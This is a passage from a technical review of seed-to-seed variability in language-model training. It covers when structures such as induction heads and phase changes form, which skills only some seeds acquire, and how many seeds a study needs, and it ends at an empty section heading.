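A standard deviation of 0.60 doublings is a factor of about 1.5, so the structure typically forms between steps 930 and 2,150. Most of this spread comes from the seeds. Saving checkpoints much more often would improve the estimated average about as much as two more runs, which would take 170 A100-hours at 410 million parameters and 10 billion tokens.

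Now suppose that all ten runs had changed between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The observed variance would be zero, and subtracting 0.083 would give a negative number. The researcher could conclude only that the seed standard deviation is probably below 0.44 doublings, since a larger one would put all ten runs in the same gap less than 5% of the time. Ten more seeds in that gap would lower the limit only to 0.34. If the researcher had saved each run's optimiser state at step 1,000, they could measure the spread directly by restarting the original ten runs there and scoring them every 50 steps up to step 2,000. This would take as much compute as two new 5,000-step runs.

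## How far timing varies between seeds in published suites

In most published measurements, runs with the same recipe reach a given stage of training at about the same step, with a standard deviation across seeds of 2% to 16% of the average step. The main exception is the 410M Pythia model, where the standard deviation for one stage is larger than the average step.

These figures come from a handful of studies. The table lists four multi-seed suites that van der Wal and colleagues compare.

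| Suite | Model sizes | Runs per size | Checkpoints per run | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | 110M | 25 | 28 for five runs, only the final one for the rest | Yes |
| Mistral GPT-2 (Stanford) | 124M, 355M | 5 | 600 | Yes |
| Llama-style runs by Madaan and colleagues | 7B | 10 | 21 | No, as of 2025 |
| PolyPythias | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M, 410M | 10 | 154 | Yes |

MultiBERTs has the most seeds, but it is of little use for dating early structures because its first trained checkpoint is at step 20,000 and only five of its 25 models have any intermediate checkpoints. The Mistral runs have the best early coverage. Their 50-step gaps between checkpoints add an error of only about 14 steps to a formation time, compared with 289 for PolyPythias after step 1,000. Five Mistral runs may well be more useful than ten PolyPythias runs for timing induction heads.

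### Phase changes in PolyPythias

Van der Wal and colleagues looked for changes in the weights as a whole, without choosing a structure in advance. They calculated 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as average size and variance, and fitted a hidden Markov model to the results. The model describes a run as moving through a few hidden states, each with its own typical statistics and its own probabilities of switching to the others. Fitting the model estimates these properties and which state each checkpoint belongs to. The resulting sequence of states is the run's training map.

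The analysis uses five states at every model size, numbered 0 to 4, so an ordinary run changes state four times. The table shows the average training step at which each change happens, in thousands.

| Size | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 31M | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70M | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
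| 160M | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410M (eight runs) | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

The ± figures are very probably standard deviations, because the paper doesn't define them but uses standard deviation to measure stability elsewhere. The 410M row leaves out two outlier runs.

At the four smaller sizes, the relative spread shrinks as training goes on, from 10% to 14% for the first change (ignoring the zero at 160M, which reflects the gap between checkpoints) to about 2% to 3% for the last. One likely reason is that every seed follows the same learning-rate schedule. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the speed at which the models' internal representations of grammar and meaning changed roughly followed the learning rate, peaking around step 2,000, where the warmup ends. A shared schedule would therefore make the seeds change at similar times. If this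 explains the small spreads, they may not carry over to a recipe with a constant learning rate.

At 410M, the second change comes at step 35,000 on average with a standard deviation of 24,100, compared with 18,000 and 800 at 160M. The first change comes at step 18,000 on average with a standard deviation of 22,600. Since no run can change state before step 0, a few late runs must be pulling that average up. For example, five runs changing at about step 2,000 and three at about step 45,000 would give the published figures. The same split fits the next two changes, and would put the five early runs at about steps 17,500 and 58,000, close to the 160M averages. This split is inferred only from the averages and standard deviations, and other patterns fit too. But if the runs do fall into two clusters (a bimodal outcome), the average for the first change is not typical of any run.

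The outliers may also have distorted the dates of the other eight runs. Van der Wal and colleagues dropped the outliers from the averages, but the hidden Markov model had been fitted to all ten runs. If one or two of its five states mainly describe the outliers, the boundaries between the rest could fall in odd places for normal runs. Refitting the model to the eight normal runs would test this. Van der Wal and colleagues leave the irregularity at 410M to future work. They write that, apart from the outliers, the first change consistently falls between steps 1,000 and 10,000 at every size, but in their table the eight remaining 410M runs average 18,000.

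The state numbers aren't comparable across sizes either. Each size has its own hidden Markov model, so the change from state 1 to state 2 may not be the same event in a 14M run as in a 410M run. A change of state is also not the same as the formation of a structure. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest looking for links between the two, but warn that the early changes may vary too little across seeds to reveal any. The large spread at 410M is therefore not evidence that induction heads form at unpredictable times in that model.

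### The two outlier runs

The 410M row leaves out seeds 3 and 4, the only runs in the suite with sudden spikes in training loss. Both lost accuracy. Their training maps also differ from the rest. A normal run moves through the states in order and never goes back, but these two entered state 2 early, never reached state 3 and later returned to an earlier state.

The departure from state 2 came with a rise in the variance of the weight matrices' singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions. The weights began to look unusual long before the benchmark scores did. The variance then fell sharply, just as performance dropped.

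Van der Wal and colleagues also tried to predict each run's final accuracy from the number of checkpoints it spent in each state. The regression explained 99% of the variance at 410M but 3% at 160M. Two outliers, seeds 3 and 4, account for nearly all the variation at 410M. The regression gave them values of −0.57 and −2.80, and gave the eight normal runs values between 0.29 and 0.49. At the three smallest sizes it explained 41% to 75% of the variance, but with ten runs, four unrelated predictors would explain 44% on average. Training maps are good at identifying runs that have gone wrong, but there is little evidence that they can rank normal runs.

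To find outliers from accuracy alone, the team looked at four benchmarks and flagged any run more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. This rule has a blind spot, because extreme runs inflate the standard deviation used to judge them. If k runs out of n are equally extreme and the others are identical, each extreme run lies

√((n − k)/k)

standard deviations from the mean. With ten runs, that is 3.0 for one extreme run, 2.0 for two and 1.5 for three. Three equally bad runs could never cross the line, however bad they were, and two could only touch it. If seeds 3 and 4 both scored below average, then, the rule must have caught them on different benchmarks. A safer rule measures each run's distance from the median and compares it with the median of those distances, which still works with four extreme runs out of ten.

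Ten runs at the largest size are too few to estimate the outlier rate precisely. With two outliers, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 3% to 56%. The runs are also weak evidence that larger models are less stable, even though the 40 runs at smaller sizes had no outliers. If two outliers occurred at random among the fifty runs, both would be at the same size 18% of the time.

A loss spike doesn't always produce an outlier run. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* followed five runs of a 124M model for a million steps. Around step 500,000, one run had a small, temporary rise in loss, and its predictions briefly became less like those of the other four. A study of early structures could keep such a run with little worry. For a run like seed 4, it is sensible to report the result with and without it, because the training recipe can produce such failures.

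### Induction heads across three seeds

Aoyama and colleagues come closest to directly measuring how much the timing of a named structure varies between seeds. They trained a small transformer with three seeds in each of six configurations and reported the results on what is evidently a base-10 log scale, with standard deviations from 0.008 to 0.064. The table converts these deviations to steps and percentages.

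| Batch size | Context size | Average formation step | Spread across three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15% |
| 16 | 256 | 6,730 | 16% |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,210 | 7% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,870 | 2% |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 5% |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 8% |

The differences between rows are weak evidence of real differences in spread, because a standard deviation from three runs is a very rough estimate. The true value could be anywhere from half to six times as large. Pooling all six rows, assuming the true spread is the same in each, gives a standard deviation of about 10%, or 0.14 doublings, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 17%. Some of this spread is measurement error from the gaps between checkpoints.

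In these six configurations, the formation step depends far more on the configuration than on the seed. Its average varies by a factor of 25 across them. Training each configuration once would still have put nearly all of them in the right order. Single runs might have swapped the two with context sizes of 1,024 and 2,048 at batch size 16, because their formation steps are close.

The formula that predicts formation time from batch and context size is also fairly stable across seeds. Aoyama and colleagues fitted it separately to each seed's six runs, and the exponent for batch size averaged −0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.026. But the exponent from their full set of 35 models was −0.37, which differs from that average by about four standard deviations. The exponent therefore seems to depend more on the choice of configurations than on the seed, and more seeds of the same six configurations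 wouldn't have revealed that.

### The order in which models learn words

*Characterizing Learning Curves* measured timing on a much finer scale, following a million individual tokens in context through each of its five runs. It tracked each token's surprisal, the negative log of the probability that the model gave it, and fitted a smooth curve to these values. It defined the token's age of acquisition as the point, on a log scale of steps, where the curve first falls halfway from chance level to its minimum.

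Ages of acquisition had a correlation of 0.84 between runs, compared with 0.98 for final surprisal and 0.65 for late fluctuations in surprisal. If each token's age in a run is a shared value plus independent noise, the 0.84 correlation implies that noise makes up 16% of the variance in ages, so the standard deviation of the noise is 0.4 times the standard deviation of ages across tokens.

This is strong evidence that the order of learning is stable, but much of that order comes from how often each token occurs in the training data, which explains 76% of the variation in average age of acquisition. Every run sees the same common words most often and learns them first, so a high correlation between runs is unsurprising. The correlation also doesn't measure overall pace, since it would still be perfect if one run learned every token 20% later than another.

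The shapes of the curves are more surprising, because predictions for many tokens get better, then worse, then better again, and tend to do so at the same points in different runs. For a typical token, the curve from a second run was closer to the curve from the first than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were. Each run shuffled the data differently, so the examples a model had just seen can't explain these reversals. The cause must be something about the model's state at that stage, which the training recipe reliably produces.

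Learning curves vary more between runs for rare tokens than for common ones. A few seeds may therefore give a better estimate of when a structure forms if it handles common patterns rather than unusual words, though the paper tracked predictions and didn't look for structures.

### When seeds agree and disagree

It is also possible to compare seeds without dating anything, by measuring how similar their predictions are at each step. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) did this in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, using five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each size. Given the same text, two models p and q each assign a probability to every possible next token s. The study measures the difference between them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

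KL(p, q) = Σ p(s) × log(p(s)/q(s)), summed over all tokens s

It is zero if the models make identical predictions. The team averaged it over pairs of seeds and over 4,662 tokens of text that the models had not seen in training.

Agreement between seeds goes through four phases. Until about step 16, every model gives all tokens nearly the same probability, so agreement changes little. From step 16 to step 256, the models' predictions become much more alike as they all learn how common each token is. From step 256 to step 2,000, the models start to use context and their predictions quickly diverge. After that, the predictions slowly become more alike again. The loss falls throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 every model gets better at predicting text while the models disagree more.

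In the last phase, larger models reconverge faster, while the smallest hardly reconverge at all and finish training about as far apart as they started. The 410M models reconverged even though 410M looked like the least consistent size on the training maps. Their five seeds also included seed 3, one of the two outliers, which affected four of the ten pairs. Seeds can therefore reach similar predictions even when their weights change on quite different schedules.

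Differences in timing could explain part of the disagreement between seeds around step 1,000. If all the runs learn the same things but some are 10% ahead, their predictions will differ most when they are changing fastest, and the difference will fade once they level off. Timing can't explain all of the disagreement, because seeds of the smallest models continue to disagree for the rest of training. On rare words, seeds end up disagreeing more than they did before training began.

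Fehlauer and colleagues note that the slow return to agreement begins at about the time induction heads form, and suggest that these heads may stabilise training. The evidence for this is thin. The step number doubles between their checkpoints, so the two events could be a thousand steps apart. The learning-rate warmup also ends at around step 2,000, which they acknowledge may affect the pattern. They found the last two phases in the MultiBERTs as well, but those runs have no checkpoints between step 0 and step 20,000, so they don't help identify what triggers the change.

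Correlation can make the disagreement between seeds look trivial. In the five 124M runs, the correlation between the surprisals of any two seeds was above 0.95 at every checkpoint after step 1,000. But as Fehlauer and colleagues explain, two models that rank tokens in the same order but differ greatly in confidence will have a correlation near 1, even though their predictions are far apart.

The seeds look less alike when compared by their multiple-choice answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's answers with those of the original Pythia run, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. They suspect the early peak is an artefact of all the models choosing the same wrong answer by default. High agreement early in training is therefore poor evidence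 that the seeds have learned the same thing.

### Why final scores vary less

Benchmark scores at the end of training can be very consistent between seeds. In the ten 7B runs by Madaan and colleagues, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, averaged 70.1% with a standard deviation of 0.12 points. Scores varied more on other benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 0.87 points on the ARC-Challenge science questions (average 39.7%) and 1.75 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems (average 11.9%).

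A small spread in final scores doesn't imply a small spread in timing, because the effect of a delay on a score depends on how steeply the score is rising. If a prefix-matching score climbs from 0 to 0.8 over one doubling of the training step, two runs 0.14 doublings apart (the pooled spread for induction heads) will differ by about 0.11 during the climb and by nothing once both have levelled off. The HellaSwag results are consistent with this, since the spread between seeds averaged 0.21 points over all 21 checkpoints but 0.12 at the last one. Standard deviations from published benchmark scores are therefore a poor basis for planning a study of formation times.

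Madaan and colleagues describe the spread between seeds as generally well below a single model's 95% confidence interval, which reflects the limited number of test questions. This comparison makes the spread look relatively small, because it sets one standard deviation against an interval that extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. The standard deviation between seeds is larger than the standard error from the test questions in 5 of the 14 benchmark versions they list, including TriviaQA and the MATH problems. On those five, an error bar calculated from one model leaves out more than half of the variance.

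Even a modest spread between seeds can hide the effect of a change in recipe. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that noise often dominates comparisons between architectures with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, a typical scale for academic work. One change it studied was the Canon layer, a lightweight connection between neighbouring tokens. The follow-up, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), says that the benefit of Canon layers was generally not clear at that scale, but that they consistently improved transformers in tests that went up to 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. Scaling up made a real difference between recipes visible. Madaan and colleagues' spreads suggest why it could be hard to see in single runs, since a half-point gain on ARC-Challenge is smaller than one standard deviation between seeds.

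### Initial weights or data order

The ten 7B runs differed only in their initial weights, with the same data in the same order. Their spreads could therefore understate what a researcher would see when varying both initial weights and data order. For final loss, the 300M runs in *Pre-training under infinite compute* suggest that the difference is small, since varying only the initial weights produced 93% of the spread from varying both.

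However, each of those runs went through the same 200 million tokens 16 times in the same order, so the data seed chose one shuffle that the run repeated. Most language models train on most of their text only once, and the order might matter more or less for them. With only five runs, the true spread from initial weights could also be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured spread.

The study also has evidence from ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. Combining models lowers the loss only if they make different mistakes. Changing only the initial weights or only the data order gave most of the benefit, and changing the data order helped somewhat more. So either change alone produces models that make different predictions, even when their overall losses are almost equal.

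Both results concern finished models. Finding out which source moves formation times requires checkpoints from runs that change one source at a time. PolyPythias includes three runs at 160M that changed only the data and three that changed only the initial weights. Van der Wal and colleagues list these runs but report no results for them. Three runs of each kind are too few to show which source has the larger effect, unless the difference is very large. They might still show whether either source alone can shift the later phase changes, because the change from state 2 to state 3 at 160M has a spread of 1,500 steps across ordinary seeds, about five times the error from checkpoint spacing.

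## Structures that only some seeds acquire

With some training recipes, the seed affects whether a run acquires the structure at all, as well as when. An average over such runs may describe none of them. The spread between seeds isn't much help either, because if each run scores either 0 or 1, the standard deviation is between 0.46 and 0.50 for any success rate from 30% to 70%. The share of runs that succeed is more useful.

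Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, measured the share of seeds that learn a skill, using up to 250 seeds per model size, to explain why some skills seem to appear suddenly as language models get bigger. Loss usually falls smoothly with size, but on some benchmarks accuracy stays near zero over a range of sizes and then jumps. They argue that individual runs really do either learn the skill or not, and that the probability of learning it changes smoothly with size. Two other explanations are that the model has become large enough to learn the skill, and that all-or-nothing scoring hides gradual progress.

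### Addition and counting

They trained small transformers from scratch, with 200 seeds per size for addition and 250 for counting. In the counting task, the model received two numbers and had to list every number from the first to the second. They trained on lengths up to 30 and tested on length 60. For addition, they trained on lengths up to 35 and tested on length 40. An answer counted as correct only if every token was right.

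In the smallest addition models, every run failed the longer problems. At three layers, or at two attention heads per layer, the runs abruptly split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. As the models grew further, the share of runs with accuracy above 20% and the average score of those runs both rose gradually. The most common score still jumped, because at some size the high-scoring runs came to outnumber the low-scoring ones.

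Zhao and colleagues interpret the size at which the groups first separate as the minimum capacity for the task. Extra seeds don't help below that size. One-layer counting models all failed at length 60, regardless of width, even though they were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on.

Above the minimum, a curve with one run per size can mislead. Suppose 30% of runs succeed at one size and 70% at the next, and a researcher trains one run at each:

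| Smaller model | Larger model | Probability | What the curve shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% | A jump |
| Fails | Fails | 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% | No change |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% | No change |
| Succeeds | Fails | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% | A reversal |

A researcher who trains one seed at each size sees a jump 49% of the time, no change 42% of the time and a reversal 9% of the time. Two research groups that each did this would get different results 58% of the time. Using the same seed number at both sizes doesn't help, because it produces unrelated initial weights in networks of different sizes. Zhao and colleagues could make the counting task look like either a sudden breakthrough or a steady improvement by choosing which seed to plot.

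The share of runs that succeed doesn't always rise with model size. In four-layer models, average counting accuracy fell and then recovered as width increased. Accuracy among the successful runs (those above 50%) rose with width throughout, and the average fell only because fewer runs succeeded.

### Language models with a new final layer

Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Qwen2.5, Alibaba's openly released model family. They took the trained 0.5B and 1.5B models, replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and continued training the whole network. The training text mixed news articles with practice questions for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They used 80 reinitialisations per mixture, although their appendix gives 20 for the 1.5B model.

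When exam questions made up 5% of the data, most of the 0.5B runs scored close to 0%. Random guessing would score 25%, so these models weren't producing valid answers. With 10% exam questions, some runs stayed near zero and others reached 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher. The low-scoring and high-scoring runs therefore differed mostly in whether they had learned the answer format, and partly in how much knowledge they recovered.

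All the 1.5B runs reached the guessing level or better with only 10% exam questions. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to model size, but the larger model trained for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two, so some of the difference could come from the extra training.

Reinitialising the top of a network shows whether a model that keeps most of its trained weights rebuilds the rest in the same way each time. It also makes a narrow skill compete with general text prediction, as skills may do in ordinary pretraining (the initial training on general text). But all the runs at a given size start with the same lower layers, taken from one original training run, so they can't show whether those layers would have formed differently, or at another time, if Alibaba had trained Qwen again with a new seed. Eighty reinitialised copies of one model therefore count as only one run when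 testing a claim about the full pretraining recipe.

### Whether the scoring creates the clusters

All-or-nothing scoring can exaggerate small differences between runs, making one look like a success and another like a failure. For example, a 40-token answer might count as correct only if every token is right. If errors are independent, a model with 90% accuracy per token gets 1.5% of answers right, while one with 99% accuracy gets 67%.

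To check for this, Zhao and colleagues also scored each addition answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens. This score changes continuously with the model's probabilities, yet the runs still formed two groups. The split was less clear for counting, where the failing runs spread into a broad bump. On MMLU, the low-scoring runs formed clusters in loss that were not visible in accuracy. By contrast, the loss on the training text had a single smooth peak across the 80 seeds.

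A histogram can show two bumps by chance, so they also used Hartigan's dip test. The test uses the cumulative curve, which gives the share of runs at or below each score. If the distribution has one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the observed curve and the closest curve with that shape. A gap much larger than a single-peaked distribution would produce by chance is evidence of more than one cluster. For the 0.5B models' MMLU loss, with 10% exam questions, the test gave p < 0.001.

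The dip test is weak when one cluster is small. For two tight clusters, the dip is about half the smaller cluster's share of the runs, and the cutoff for significance at the 5% level is about 0.5/√n for n runs. The smaller cluster therefore has to hold more than roughly 1/√n of the runs, which is 11% of 80 runs but about a third of ten, so a non-significant result from ten seeds is very weak evidence against a second cluster. Detecting a failure that affects one run in twenty would take about 400 runs with this test.

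The share of runs that succeed doesn't establish that the runs form two clusters, since a threshold can also divide a single-peaked distribution. Plotting every run before choosing the threshold helps.

### Training data that leaves the rule undecided

The composition of the training data can determine whether seeds agree. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained six-layer transformers to turn statements into questions, with 50 seeds for each data mixture. For example, "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" should become "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The hierarchical rule follows sentence structure and moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, which produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

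Every question in the training data fitted both rules. The models also learned to copy statements, and Qin and colleagues varied the grammar of those statements. Some had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in the unicorn example, which favours the hierarchical rule. Others had the clause at the end, which favours the linear rule. Every model scored 100% on test questions that fitted both rules, so only sentences on which the rules disagree, like the unicorn example, showed which rule a model had learned.

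Without any interrupted sentences in the data, none of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule. When all the copied statements were of that kind, the models strongly favoured it, but replacing just 1% of them with the other kind made it noticeably less likely. Mixed data also made more runs unstable, with accuracy on the unicorn-type sentences swinging up and down during training. Qin and colleagues measured this by averaging the absolute change in accuracy between consecutive checkpoints, which were 2,000 steps apart:

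TV = (1/T) × Σ |Acc(t) − Acc(t − 1)|

Here T is the number of checkpoints. All the stable runs finished at either 0% or 100%, while the least stable ones tended to finish in between. The two clusters were clear only after the unstable runs were excluded. For an unstable run, the final score depends on where training happened to stop, and the first checkpoint above a threshold isn't a meaningful measure of when the structure formed.

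The variety of the data also mattered. When the copied statements had fewer than five distinct grammatical structures, the models memorised them instead of learning a general rule. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, the models reliably learned the hierarchical rule. *Physics of Language Models* describes something similar in reasoning tasks, where models trained without examples of two-step problems may unpredictably learn three-step ones after long training. When results differ across seeds, a researcher may therefore learn more by changing the data than by adding seeds.

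Zhao and colleagues repeated the question task with 80 seeds per setting and twice as many training steps. When 90% of the copied statements favoured the hierarchical rule, three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy. Most six-layer models reached 100%, but some fell to 0%. The larger models each applied one rule consistently, but the rule differed between seeds, so increasing the size made the runs less alike. Reporting only the average can hide this variation, because seven runs at 100% and three at 0% have the same average as ten runs at 70%.

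### Three circuits for the same task

Models trained from different seeds can also learn the same task in different ways. An induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so a three-layer transformer with one head per layer can build the pair in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* trained several thousand such models to test which pair wins. Each model started with random strengths for the connections from layer 1 to layer 2 and from layer 2 to layer 3, while the other connections in the analysis started at zero. After training, the team kept only one circuit at a time and counted the one with the lowest loss as the winner.

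The two starting strengths largely decided which circuit won. A strong connection between layers 2 and 3 favoured the circuit in those layers. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 won only when both connections started strong, even though it uses only one of them. The study suggests this is because a strong connection between layers 2 and 3 holds back the circuit in layers 1 and 3, which leaves room for the circuit in layers 1 and 2. The boundaries around the region where the layer 2 and 3 circuit won were sharp, so a tiny change in starting strength could switch the outcome. The boundary between the other two circuits, which share the layer 1 head and can cooperate, was more gradual.

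After every training step, the team projected the weights back onto seven directions that make up the three circuits, so no other solution could develop. A full-size model has hundreds of heads and many more possible pairs, so two starting strengths are unlikely to predict the winner there.

Even so, the experiment shows that the share of seeds that acquire a structure depends on how the researcher defines it. Nearly every run may qualify if the definition is "an induction head somewhere", but only some will if it is "an induction head in layer 2", although all the models can do the same task. The disambiguating heads in the 14M Pythia model raise the same problem, since their layer varied between seeds.

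### Width as a substitute for restarts

If success depends on a lucky start, a researcher can improve the odds by training again with new seeds or by making the network wider, which gives each run more random starting points. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) analyzes this tradeoff for a task called sparse parity. The task is like having n switches, of which only k control a light, and flipping any one of those k always changes whether the light is on. The network is trained on random switch settings paired with the state of the light, and has to learn which switches matter. Looking at fewer than k of the relevant switches gives no information about the light, so partial progress is hard to detect.

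Edelman and colleagues proved a limit on training by noisy gradient steps. Let r be the number of parameters, T the number of steps, τ the error in each gradient and δ the probability of success. For the hardest choice of switches, training can succeed with a probability above δ only if

rT / (τ²δ) > ½ × C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k switches from n. Reducing the gradient error to τ takes about 1/τ² training examples, so parameters, steps and data can partly replace one another. The maximum probability of success is proportional to the number of parameters, r. A network with a tenth of the parameters therefore has a tenth of the maximum probability, and ten restarts of it have the same combined maximum as one run of the large network.

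This is a minimum requirement, and meeting it doesn't guarantee success. To show that training can succeed, they analysed two-layer networks in which each neuron starts out connected to s randomly chosen switches. A neuron is lucky if those include all k relevant ones, which happens with a probability of about (s/n)^k. Lucky neurons need far less data to find the answer. In a simplified version, in which one lucky neuron is enough, the chance that at least one of R runs with w neurons each will succeed is

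1 − (1 − p)^(wR)

where p is the probability that a given neuron is lucky. Only the product wR matters. If four switches are relevant and each neuron starts connected to a fifth of them all, p is 1/625. One network with 100 neurons then succeeds 15% of the time. Ten such networks have an 80% chance of at least one success, and so does a single network with 1,000 neurons.

About 200,000 training runs, on networks 10 to 100,000 neurons wide, supported the general pattern. Wider networks succeeded more often and needed less data and fewer steps. This was also true with ordinary dense initial weights, which the proofs of success don't cover.

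Sparse parity is an extreme case, and the networks in those experiments had no attention. But Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in small transformers in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. In one of their tasks, each output bit was the parity of three of the 16 input bits. Adding attention heads consistently lowered the final loss, and even a model with 128 one-dimensional heads solved the task. They suggest that each head searches for the right pattern independently. One-dimensional heads learned much more slowly on a second task, which required heads to store more information.

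Compute grows faster with width in a transformer than in a two-layer network. In a two-layer network, compute is proportional to width, so ten narrow runs take about as much as one run that is ten times wider. In a transformer with heads of a fixed size, doubling the width doubles the number of heads but roughly quadruples the parameters, so four runs at the original width take about as much compute as one double-width run and have twice as many heads in total. If each head had an independent chance of success, restarts would take less compute than added width to get at least one success. But heads aren't always independent, since induction circuits can interfere with one another, and in the counting task extra width sometimes lowered the share of runs that succeeded.

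### Evidence from full pretraining

The best evidence from ordinary pretraining comes from the PolyPythias runs. Baherwani and colleagues gave every model a prompt in which an earlier string repeats, and counted the model as able to continue the repeat if its top prediction at the final checkpoint was the correct next token. At the smaller sizes, some seeds never acquired this skill. All ten seeds did at 160M and at 410M, although ten successes out of ten at one size are still compatible with a true failure rate of about one in four. Larger models acquired the skill earlier on average, but the timing varied between seeds at every size.

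They then tested whether the model had lacked the right attention patterns before it acquired the skill. For each successful run, they took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint with the skill and inserted them into the previous checkpoint. This recovered most of the improvement in the correct token's probability. The heads included a previous-token head and a copying head, the two parts of an induction circuit. Three other tasks gave similar results, including one in which the model must identify which person in a sentence receives something.

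These results are compatible with Trott's finding that previous-token heads appear at a regular time across Pythia seeds, because a model can have such a head and still fail the prompt. The model passes only if other heads use that head's output well enough to make the correct token the top prediction. The probability of the correct token jumped between neighbouring checkpoints, which suggests a real change in the model, though the checkpoints are too far apart to show how abrupt it was.

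Some structures form in every seed, as induction heads did in all 18 repeated runs by Aoyama and colleagues. Seeds are more likely to differ when a structure is near the limit of what the training recipe can learn. When a task is well beyond that limit, all the seeds may fail. In *Physics of Language Models*, for example, 1.3-billion-parameter models could only guess on a two-step problem that required matching people to birth years.

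A whole run can also fail for reasons unrelated to any particular skill. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) trained eight seeds with the same standard recipe on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Five finished with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) between 19.0 and 19.7, and the three that failed finished at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. With only eight seeds, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 9% to 76%. Failures like these are easy to spot in the loss, unlike those in the question task, where every model did perfectly on ordinary test examples.

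There is much less evidence from larger models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model differed only in their seed. Two scored about 76%, and the third scored 68.7%. The paper attributes the low score to an occasional failure rather than ordinary noise, but three runs are too few to tell which it was. The 95% confidence interval for the between-seed spread ran from 2.3 to 27.7 percentage points.

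## Calculating how many seeds a claim needs

The number of seeds a study needs depends on what it claims, how much runs of the same recipe differ, and how precise the result has to be. A short formula gives a usable seed count for every kind of claim except one about a single trained model. In these formulas, n is the number of runs.

Earlier guidance dealt mainly with final scores. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how the number of seeds affects the risk of a wrong conclusion when comparing two reinforcement-learning algorithms. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier and colleagues, 2021) also considers variation from the choice of data and training settings. The same statistics work for formation times, preferably on a log scale.

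### Typical time and spread

The usual range for an average is the t-interval:

mean ± t × s/√n

Here s is the between-seed spread, and t is a multiplier that corrects for estimating s from only a few runs. For a 95% confidence interval (a range built by a method that captures the true average 95% of the time), t is 12.7 with two runs, 4.3 with three, 2.8 with five and 2.3 with ten. With more runs, it falls slowly towards 1.96.

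The phase changes that van der Wal and colleagues measured show how much s matters. At 160M, the second change came at step 18,000 on average, with a spread of 800 across ten seeds, which gives an interval of ± 600. At 410M, it came at step 35,000 on average, with a spread of 24,100 across eight seeds, which gives ± 20,000. Matching the 160M precision would take nearly 7,000 runs at 410M. If the 410M runs really fall into two clusters, it would be better to report the share of runs in each cluster and the typical time within it.

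More seeds would narrow the interval without correcting a systematic error in the dates. If the team dated each change to the first checkpoint in the new state, the 1,000-step gaps between checkpoints made the dates about 500 steps late on average, which is almost as large as the ±600-step margin.

The first few extra seeds narrow the interval most. It extends 9.0 times the spread on either side with two runs, 2.5 times with three and 1.2 times with five. Eventually, halving the interval takes four times as many runs.

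The spread itself is harder to estimate. If the runs follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true spread goes from

s × √((n − 1)/χ²(97.5%)) to s × √((n − 1)/χ²(2.5%))

The two χ² values are percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which describes how sums of squared normal errors vary. With three seeds, the true spread could be anywhere from 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate. With ten, the range is 0.69 to 1.8 times, so the true spread at 160M, estimated at 800 steps, could be anywhere from 550 to 1,460. This interval depends more on the assumption of normality than the t-interval does, and a single outlier run can make it unreliable.

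Showing that one recipe is more variable than another is harder still. With ten runs of each, one estimated standard deviation has to be at least 2.0 times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, and with three runs of each, at least 6.2 times.

Pooling seeds from several recipes can help estimate the spread between seeds when that spread is similar across recipes on a log scale. Aoyama and colleagues trained three seeds for each of six recipes, which gives 12 degrees of freedom, as many as 13 runs of a single recipe. A researcher who needs only a rough spread for planning can therefore run two or three seeds for each of several recipes.

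### Counting runs instead of data points

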